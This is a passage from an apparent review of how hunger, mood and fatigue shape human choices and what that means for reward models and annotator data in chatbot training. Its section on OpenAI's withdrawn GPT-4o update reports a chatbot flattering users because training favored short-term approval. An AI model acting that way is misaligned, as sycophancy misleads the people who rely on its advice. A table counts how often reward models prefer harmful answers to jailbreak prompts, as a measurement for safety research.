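In the snack experiment, for example, a program without data on hunger would best predict the advance choices by answering "unhealthy" every time, and it would be right 50.5% of the time. With data on whether each person would be hungry when eating, it could predict "unhealthy" for the hungry and "healthy" for the full, and it would be right 66.5% of the time. For the choices made on the day, predicting "unhealthy" for everyone is right 83% of the time, and data on hunger doesn't improve that, because most people in every group took the unhealthy snack. Hunger still affected those choices, since 90% of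 the hungry people took an unhealthy snack, compared with 76% of the full ones. A program could use that difference only if it estimated probabilities instead of just predicting the more likely choice.

In music, time of day seems more closely related to collections of songs than to single songs. Heggli and colleagues trained a neural network to assign music to one of the five blocks and had 89 people test it on 253 of their own playlists. They agreed with its choice for 63% of the playlists. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, although people may have been inclined to accept a suggestion they had already seen. Agreement was 82% for playlists the network assigned to the evening and 35% for those it assigned to the late night and early morning. In a separate survey, 176 people rated how likely they were to play 15 individual songs in each block. They preferred the morning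 and late-night songs at the predicted times, had no clear preference about when to hear the afternoon and evening songs, and preferred to hear the night songs at other times.

Mood is harder to use than time of day, because music can either match a mood or change it. Even if a recommender correctly detects that a listener is sad, the listener may want a sad song or something cheering. The recommender also has to infer mood from something other than the choice it is predicting, such as the first three songs of a session when it is predicting the fourth.

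### The hungry judges

A study of parole hearings shows how easily a pattern with another cause can be attributed to a bodily state. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms and other features of the case.

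Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving prisoners where they were. They didn't claim to have shown that hunger was responsible, since a meal break also brings rest and perhaps a better mood. One result counts somewhat against hunger, which should grow with time. When they included both the number of cases since the break and the minutes elapsed in their analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. But the two measures rise together, so their effects are difficult to separate.

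Critics suggested that the order of the cases might explain the decline. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski suspected that the judges had arranged the cases in some order without the researchers noticing. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in each session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner wrote in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they didn't report whether it was as large as before.

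Glöckner's own explanation depends on the length of the cases. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. Suppose for simplicity that every favorable case takes eight minutes and every unfavorable one takes five, and that a judge who is neither tired nor hungry decides each case on its merits. If the judge has six minutes left before lunch and avoids starting a case that would run over, the only case he or she will hear is one that ends in refusal. The longer case opens the next session, which raises the share of favorable rulings there.

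Glöckner simulated such a judge, using the actual average times and cases in random order. The simulated rulings declined much as the real ones did. But Glöckner assumed that judges can roughly tell how long the next case will take, for example from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Without this foresight, the simulated decline was only about 15%, and it appeared only because Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had.

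In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues, a group that includes two members of the original team, analyzed 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system. They kept late cases, which the first study had dropped. The share of favorable rulings again fell within a session, but only from about 60% to about 30%. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline came mainly from judges aiming for a certain session length. The presence of a lawyer didn't explain it either. Some decline therefore seems to be real, but about half as large as first reported. Meier and colleagues leave open whether mental fatigue, mood, hunger or something else causes it.

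A program given the number of cases a judge had heard since the last break could predict these rulings fairly well, whichever explanation is right. But it would need the right explanation to predict what happens when conditions change. If tiredness causes the refusals, more frequent breaks should reduce them, but if the schedule causes them, extra breaks would only change which cases come last.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations when decision-makers don't control the order of their cases. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines credit decisions at a bank where an electronic system assigned the applications, so loan officers couldn't save the difficult ones for later. The researchers also checked whether the time of day predicted which borrowers would repay, because a link would have meant that riskier applications arrived at particular hours.

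Music services create a similar problem for themselves. If a service promotes calm playlists after ten at night, its log will show people playing calm music at that hour. A model trained on that log may attribute the pattern to listeners' moods, even though the service's promotions helped produce it.

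## Reward models that cannot see the rater's state

A reward model usually has even less information about a person's state than a music service does. Its training data doesn't record the rater's tiredness, mood or recent reading. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the Bradley–Terry model learns from data with this kind of hidden context.

The value of an option can be written as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, which might be the rater's mood, identity or instructions, or a random slip. For each value of z, the rater picks the option with the higher u. The data show only how often each option wins across all values of z, and the reward model has to fit those results with a score that depends on the option alone.

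### A vote among moods

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a term from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value.

The reason lies in where training stops. The penalty is at its lowest when no small change to any score would reduce it. For the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

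sum over other options c of 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of a − score of c))) = sum over c of P(a beats c)

Raising an option's score raises its predicted chance of beating each opponent. So of any two options, the one with the higher score has more predicted wins, and because predicted wins equal actual wins, it also has more actual wins.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a user with a joking reply, A, or a plain one, B. The user enjoys jokes in most moods but hates them when upset:

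| Reply | Value in 60% of moods | Value in 40% of moods | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (joking) | 1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| B (plain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user picks A in 60% of comparisons, so A scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring reply always jokes, which is worth −1.4 to the user on average. If the user instead rated each reply with a number, a model fitted to the ratings would learn the averages and score B higher, which is worth 0. Given the user's mood, a chatbot could joke only when jokes were welcome, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

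Comparisons favor the wrong reply because they don't record how strongly the user prefers one reply to the other. If the joke were worth −0.5 to an upset user instead of −5, its average value would be 0.4, and always joking would be better than never joking. But the user would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons like these, however many there are.

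Random errors can supply some of the missing information. Suppose that within each mood the user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and so makes more mistakes when the two values are close. The user then picks the joke 73% of the time in a good mood and less than 1% in a bad one. The overall rate is 44%, so the fitted score favors the plain reply. But an upset user can't reject the joke more than 100% of the time, so if good moods made up 70% of the total, the user would pick the joke at least 51% of the time, no matter how much it hurt in the other 30%.

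With more than two options, the ranking also depends on which options the developers include. Suppose they add C, a slightly worse version of the plain reply, B. The user's order is A, B, C in a good mood and B, C, A in a bad one. The joke, A, still beats each plain reply 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70% and it now ranks first. If the two orders belonged to two groups of annotators instead of two moods, the larger group could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B.

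Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from students who mostly have high incomes. Most of these students would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less often, although the information is very valuable to the few who need it.

The fitted ranking matches the average values when hidden context shifts every option by an independent random amount from the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. Simple random error meets this condition, but a mood that changes the value of a joke by six points and leaves the value of a plain reply unchanged does not. Numerical ratings avoid this problem but give the most weight to the most extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could also be dangerous.

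### Distributional preference learning

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version gives each response a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The chance of choosing a over b is the chance that a random draw from a's curve is higher than one from b's. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. The width of the range represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so the range can stay wide even with unlimited data.

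The ranges yield a measure of how much the reward model is missing:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.75. Differences between responses then account for three-quarters of the variation in value, and hidden context accounts for the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When developers pool the two halves, the criterion used for each judgment becomes hidden context.

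| Training data | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of r² correctly reflect the hidden context that pooling adds. But they give quite different values for the same data, so an r² is informative only when compared with others from the same version. A low r² also doesn't identify the cause, because moods, lasting differences between people and random slips all reduce it.

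The researchers also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
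| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the bottom 1% of the range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, not from the range itself. Using the low end penalizes answers that are helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other.

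The bell-curve version would still give the joking reply a higher mean than the plain reply, because the joke wins more than half the time and a bell curve's mean is also its midpoint. A cautious rule might choose the plain reply because the joke's range is wide, but then a user in a good mood would never receive the joke. Reaching the 0.6 requires knowing the user's mood at that moment, not just that a reply's value varies.

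### Hidden context that lasts

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that distributional preference learning describes each option separately. It therefore discards what they call "persistent annotator identity", the fact that the same hidden context can affect many judgments. Their argument concerns groups of people, but it also applies to a mood that lasts all evening. Suppose a listener is equally likely to be calm or lively:

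| Song | Value when calm | Value when lively |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Songs A and B are each worth 1 in one mood and 0 in the other, and song C is the reverse. Each mood occurs half the time, so all three songs have the same range of values. A model that stores only these ranges can't distinguish a playlist of A and B from one of B and C. But if the mood lasts through both songs, the first playlist is worth either 2 or 0, while the second is always worth 1. Losing the link between mood and value matters in tasks with several connected steps, though Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that it doesn't when a reward model scores one chatbot response at a time.

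Their alternative keeps a collection of complete reward functions, each of which could describe one group of raters. An algorithm goes through the recorded comparisons in random order and drops every candidate function that disagrees with the current comparison, unless that would leave none. When two comparisons conflict, the one that comes first determines which candidates survive, so different orders produce different survivors. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

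In a grid world, some raters wanted a program to reach its goal through the top door and others through the bottom one. The method found a good route through each door, while a simpler method found only one good route. On the jailbreak test, the method preferred the harmful answer 17.6% of the time using average scores and 15.0% using low scores, close to the cautious categorical model's 13.4%.

The method's theory assumes that raters never make random errors and defines a group as people who rank everything identically. A rater who is calm on Monday and lively on Tuesday would belong to two groups. A system could store a reward function for each mood, but it would still need a few comparisons from the current evening to choose between them.

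### When state effects survive averaging

Passing moods might seem harmless in a large dataset, because they push some judgments one way and some the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine when that stops being true. Let p₀ be the usual chance that raters choose one response over another, f the share of judgments that come from raters in an altered state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the chance. Then:

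overall chance = p₀ + f × δ

The effects of raters' states average out as the dataset grows if they are independent and centered on zero. If they mostly shift judgments in the same direction, a bias of f × δ remains however many judgments the developers collect, even when the raters' states are independent.

Suppose 20% of judgments come from distressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a comforting response over a neutral one. If raters would usually split evenly, the comforting response now wins 53% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge this effect. A penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting point, and at the theoretical optimum, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by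 a factor of 3.3, so a model that had given the two responses equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

Raters' states may also be correlated. People who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same disturbing material, could all have a bad week at once. Suppose 1,000 raters each make one judgment, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under a standard formula for clustered samples, their judgments are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. On an evenly balanced question, the typical error in the result would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. Shared moods might even out over several years, but a reward model trained on data from one bad week would reflect them.

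Developers often test a reward model on judgments held out of its training data. That test can't detect the bias if the same raters made those judgments in the same state.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to favor responses that validate feelings immediately and postpone practical advice. They report no measured effect, and their numbers for the size of the bias are illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from ranking chatbot responses.

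The hypothesis's most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with the total amount of distressing material the rater has seen. Testing this would require AI companies' private records, and researchers would have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for the topic, the chatbot version and the instructions.

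Outsiders can examine only the finished models. These should validate feelings much more in response to grief or loneliness than to factual questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3. The pilot would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' states caused that style, since a company might have trained its model to be warm.

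### Using the time of a judgment

Developers who know when each judgment was made, but nothing else about the rater's state, can still use the timing, for example by giving recent judgments more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method multiplies each judgment's penalty by γᵏ, where k is the number of time steps between it and the newest judgment and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.95, a judgment counts half as much as the newest one after about 14 steps, and 8% as much after 50.

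The tests simulated changes in preference. In the first, one reward model labeled the older pairs and another labeled the newer ones. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, the weighted method predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that weighted all judgments equally. In another test, opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the others. It also did as well as the standard method when preferences hadn't changed. Simply adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

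The drawback is that the method makes less use of old data. Its theoretical error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of judgments, compared with n^(−1/2) for methods designed for stable preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

Weighting choices by age suits a lasting change, such as an acquired taste, but not a state that comes and goes. The diner who alternates between pizza and salad has always chosen salad most recently before lunch. With γ at 0.5, the weighted record favors salad by two to one just before the diner orders pizza, and the reverse is true just before the diner orders salad. With γ at 0.95, the program rates the two dishes almost equally at both meals.

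Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, compare only judgments made within a few seconds of each other. Their data came from 50 people who watched a program learn three games and continuously rated its play from −1 to 1. The viewers often gave very different ratings to nearly identical play at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that the viewers' expectations rose, so they rewarded the program for exploring at first but later penalized it for not heading toward the goal.

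Suppose each rating equals the quality of the play minus the viewer's current standard. Play of quality 0.6 gets a rating of 0.5 when the standard is 0.1. Play of quality 0.8 gets only 0.2 once the standard has risen to 0.6, so the worse play has the higher rating. If the viewer rates both under the same standard, the standard cancels out of the comparison and the better play gets the higher rating.

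Ji and Chen take ten consecutive ratings at a time, which cover about five seconds and make 45 pairs. In each pair, they treat the segment of play with the higher rating as preferred, but count the pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. They then fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to each viewer's pairs.

With data from the 15 viewers who scored highest on cognitive tests, programs trained this way did better in all three games than programs trained on predictions of the raw ratings. Dropping either the short windows or the rule for ties made them worse. With data from all 50 viewers, programs trained this way did slightly worse than the older method in one game. Having all the viewers' reward models vote on each pair gave the best results, and in two games it beat a reward designed by experts.

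Comparing replies within a short window cancels out the viewer's standard only because that standard affects all options equally. A bad mood makes the joking reply worse and leaves the plain one unchanged, so these comparisons would still favor the joke 60% of the time and the plain reply 40% of the time. They would also discard the sizes of the rating differences, which are needed to see that always joking is a bad policy.

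### Adding the user's history

Several reward models from 2026 take a user's past choices as an extra input. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates each user's preferences from earlier comparisons. It mainly addresses differences between users, such as when one prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones.

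*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also allows for differences within one person, who might want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. The model uses the current request and some of the user's past choices to write a description of what the user probably wants. It turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. On standard tests, it improved on earlier personalized reward models by an average of 2.31%. Combining several descriptions with the preferences of similar users added about 3%. However, to limit the input length, the system selects past choices at random, so it can leave out the most recent ones, which matter most for satiation.

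*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding a user's history to the input of standard reward models made them less accurate, because they had been trained only on prompts and responses. The researchers had to train specialized models to use the history.

Knowing who the user is may also leave most of the variation unexplained. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) found that stable differences between people accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits expressed in a collection of Reddit posts. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that this calculation didn't remove measurement noise. Some of the other 73% is therefore error, not a change of state. The traits people express in posts are also not the same as their preferences.

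*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring a user's current reward from a few examples, so that developers don't have to retrain the model whenever preferences change. It proves that recording how long people take to choose can make it possible to identify a reward that choices alone leave uncertain. People tend to choose faster when one option is much better, so response times could recover some of the information about preference strength that comparisons lose. For example, an upset user would probably reject the joking reply very quickly.

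A complete history is useful only if a model draws the right conclusion from it. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HorizonBench* with six months of simulated conversations for each of 360 users, during which life events changed some of the users' preferences. One user enjoyed Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive and began to want direct answers, though she never said so. Language models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time.

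That result overstates how much trouble the models had with changed preferences in particular. On average, they were only 2.7 points less accurate when a preference had changed than when it hadn't. Of their wrong answers, 29.2% matched the user's old preference, compared with the 25% expected if the errors had been evenly spread. The test was also harder because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

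A follow-up with 200 questions about changed preferences isolates the problem better because GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the relevant conversations and didn't have to search through months of text. They scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Without it, the models often failed to infer the new preference from the evidence they had. People found this easier. In a separate check of 60 questions, at least two of three annotators identified the intended new preference 87% of the time.

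### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which record how users feel about a reply soon after reading it. Someone who asks about a poor business plan may enjoy the chatbot's praise at first and regret acting on it a month later. Both reactions can be sincere, but the rating usually captures only the first.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of what went wrong with the update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a later account, it added that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

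OpenAI's checks before the release relied on much the same kind of feedback. In a small trial, the company looked at users' ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Before withdrawing the update, the company tried to limit the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions.

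OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, test new models for flattery and be willing to block a release over poor behavior even when user trials looked good. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A system can therefore use a person's history to please them in the moment as well as to learn what they will value later. Neither account includes data on how the same users rated the same replies later, so the gap between their immediate and later approval is unknown.

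## How stable annotators' judgments are

OpenAI would have had to ask the same users about the same flattering reply a month later to learn whether they still liked it. Preference datasets rarely include such repeats. More often, several people judge each item once, which measures how much people disagree with each other but not how often one person would change their answer.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two chatbot replies and 60 choose A. Perhaps 60 of them always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, or perhaps each of them picks A 60% of the time. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't distinguish these cases, but asking the same 100 people again would. If their preferences are fixed, everyone will repeat their answer, but if each choice is random with a 60% chance of A, only about 52% will (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This percentage is the test–retest agreement, the share of items on which a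 person gives the same answer when asked again.

Annotators whose own judgments are unstable also agree less with each other. If all annotators have the same tastes but pick the reply they like better only 80% of the time, two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, and one annotator asked twice gives the same answer on 68% of pairs too. Disagreement between annotators is therefore evidence that their tastes differ only when they agree with themselves more often than with each other.

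de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The text was blurred except under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could also track what people read. Annotators who went back and forth between the two replies disagreed with others more often, and so did slower readers. de Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If they are right, some of these disagreements come from people who might have answered differently on another day, but nobody judged a pair twice.

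Repeats are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, preferably in a different session. In their example, a job of 10,000 judgments costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In the largest retest covered here, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and any violent crimes.

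Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person departed from their own most common answer. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. This measure makes people look more consistent than test–retest agreement would, because two answers from someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will differ 32% of the time. If everyone were equally stable, departure rates of 6% to 20% would correspond to test–retest agreement of about 89% to 68%.

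The measure also has a low ceiling. A person who tossed a coin for all six answers across three sessions would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, because the usual answer is whichever came up more often. An average of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect stability to coin tossing.

People changed their answers more when the choice involved more trade-offs. The repeated pairs ranged from easy ones, where seven of the eight features favored the same patient, to hard ones, where four features favored each. The researchers also estimated how hard each person found each pair by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's other choices and checking how close the two patients' scores were. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer, when the person used more features, and when they took longer to decide.

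Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability isn't just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all reversals as noise, also predicts more of them when two scores are close. Part of the link may also come from using the fitted model to measure difficulty. When someone answers erratically, the model gives every feature a small weight, so every pair looks close and therefore hard.

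### Four groups of participants

A person may answer six repeated pairs the same way even if their general approach changes. To check for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then applied the models from different sessions to 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the models agreed, adjusting for chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs when chance would produce 50%, the adjusted agreement is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

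Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers then split participants at the median on both measures:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Simple approach, relying more and more on one feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Same trend, from a more complex starting point |
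| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | The most features, with shifting weights |

Noise alone could produce the pattern in the last row. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so someone who answers erratically would get different weights in each session even if their views stayed the same. The researchers also measured the shift in weights by adding up the changes from one session to the next, so the total could only grow.

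People in the least stable group were also harder to predict. A neural network fitted to each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. For a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will be wrong 20% of the time.

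The best evidence of real change comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. For three of the four starting sessions, the model's errors for the least stable group grew with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would make the error rate high from the beginning but wouldn't make it rise. However, the error rate would also rise if people became more careless during the study.

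Keswani and colleagues couldn't determine why people changed. Participants who came to rely on a single feature may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better. Those who kept using many features may not have formed a settled view, or they may have thought carefully about each case. The researchers call this a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone and recommend also asking people for their reasons. They note that their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and that a longer study might find larger changes.

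### The same chatbot replies three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest on a task closer to chatbot training. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model had written both replies, one using stored facts about the participant and one without them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

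| Original judgment | Preferred the same reply again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Weaker preferences were less likely to recur, as they would be if they reflected a smaller gap between two scores. But with so few judgments, a 15-point difference could easily be chance. Not every change was a reversal, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time.

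The overall agreement of 68% is what we would expect from someone who picks the reply they like better 80% of the time. It is also close to what the hardest kidney choices imply. In this case, though, changes in the participants' state could explain some of the disagreement. The questions came from their own lives, so a person who wanted a recipe on Monday may have cooked the meal by Thursday and no longer need the answer. The retest didn't record whether people still needed what they had asked for.

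### When there is no preference to measure

Behavioral scientists have long offered a more skeptical explanation, that people often answer questions without having a preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seemed to answer despite having no opinion. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that offering a "don't know" option changes survey results greatly. Such answers, known as non-attitudes, fail to predict what people do.

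The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option over another but rated the second higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

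A constructed preference can still be predictable. If someone reliably chooses a treatment when its outcomes are described in terms of survival and refuses it when they are described in terms of mortality, a program that recorded the wording would predict both choices. The person has a state-dependent preference, with the wording as the state, although most people wouldn't want a system to respect it. Someone with a non-attitude has no ranking in any state, so recording more about the occasion wouldn't help predict their choices.

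Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. Measurement artifacts arise when someone misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply. Genuine preferences hold up over time and across equivalent wordings. They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart.

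| Kind of response | Example | One person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that just repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

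The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so the cases don't show how common each kind is among ordinary judgments. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about the content, and they didn't ask the annotators what they had been thinking. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category, and none of the cases about values or taste.

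The greeting is the most convincing example, but it has other possible explanations. An annotator who finds a greeting neither good nor bad still has to put the slider somewhere. The annotator's standard may also have changed, as the viewers' standards apparently did when they rated a program learning to play games. A greeting could get 100 for being a good greeting and 10 for being less useful than the reply the annotator had just read.

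### Noticing a swapped choice

A person with a clear preference would presumably notice if someone attributed the opposite one to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with 50 annotators, who each chose the better reply in 20 pairs. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen reply alone on a new page and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu instead presented the rejected reply as their choice.

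The annotators did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people didn't object to any. One person had picked a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate. Other explanations were too vague to fit one reply better than the other, and some described the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests that the person remembered it.

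Wu treats this failure, called choice blindness, as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. Choice blindness is weaker evidence of instability than a retest would be, because nobody had to choose again. A person may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one next time. The page also never showed the two replies side by side, and some people may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. In the whole group, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a questionnaire at the end.

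Earlier experiments, which Wu cites, suggest that such swaps can change what people want. When researchers swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, the false choices influenced which faces those people picked later. In these cases, the first answer helped create the preference that a second answer would measure. A retest could then find high agreement even if the person had no preference to begin with.

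### Learning on the job

Annotators may also change their answers because they get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch.

On average, annotators repeated 65% of their labels for a technique in the second round. Agreement between a person's two rounds was 0.44, on a scale like the one de Langis and colleagues used, and agreement between different people was about 0.32, so people agreed with themselves only a little more than with others. If the two figures are comparable, most of the disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all shared one point of view.

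Some of the changes look like progress. Annotators often replaced the broad label "liking" with more specific ones, keeping only 41% of the original "liking" labels, compared with about 75% for flattery. They also worked faster and felt more certain. Experts in psychology or communication had more stable labels than non-experts (0.51 compared with 0.39), but they also showed clearer signs of improvement, such as describing more of the possible consequences.

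The later labels were slightly more useful for training. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the test labels better with 30 examples from the second round (0.536) than with 30 from the first (0.521). But the test labels came from dialogues that the same annotators labeled between the two rounds, so the later examples may have matched them better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, even if those habits didn't make their labels more accurate. The annotators also had a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice wasn't the only thing that changed.

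Recognizing flattery is a skill, and some answers are better than others, so Markiewicz and colleagues had reason to look for improvement. This reasoning is harder to apply to preferences. Someone who comes to prefer shorter chatbot replies after reading hundreds of them may have learned to spot padding or may just be tired of reading.

### Discounting unreliable raters

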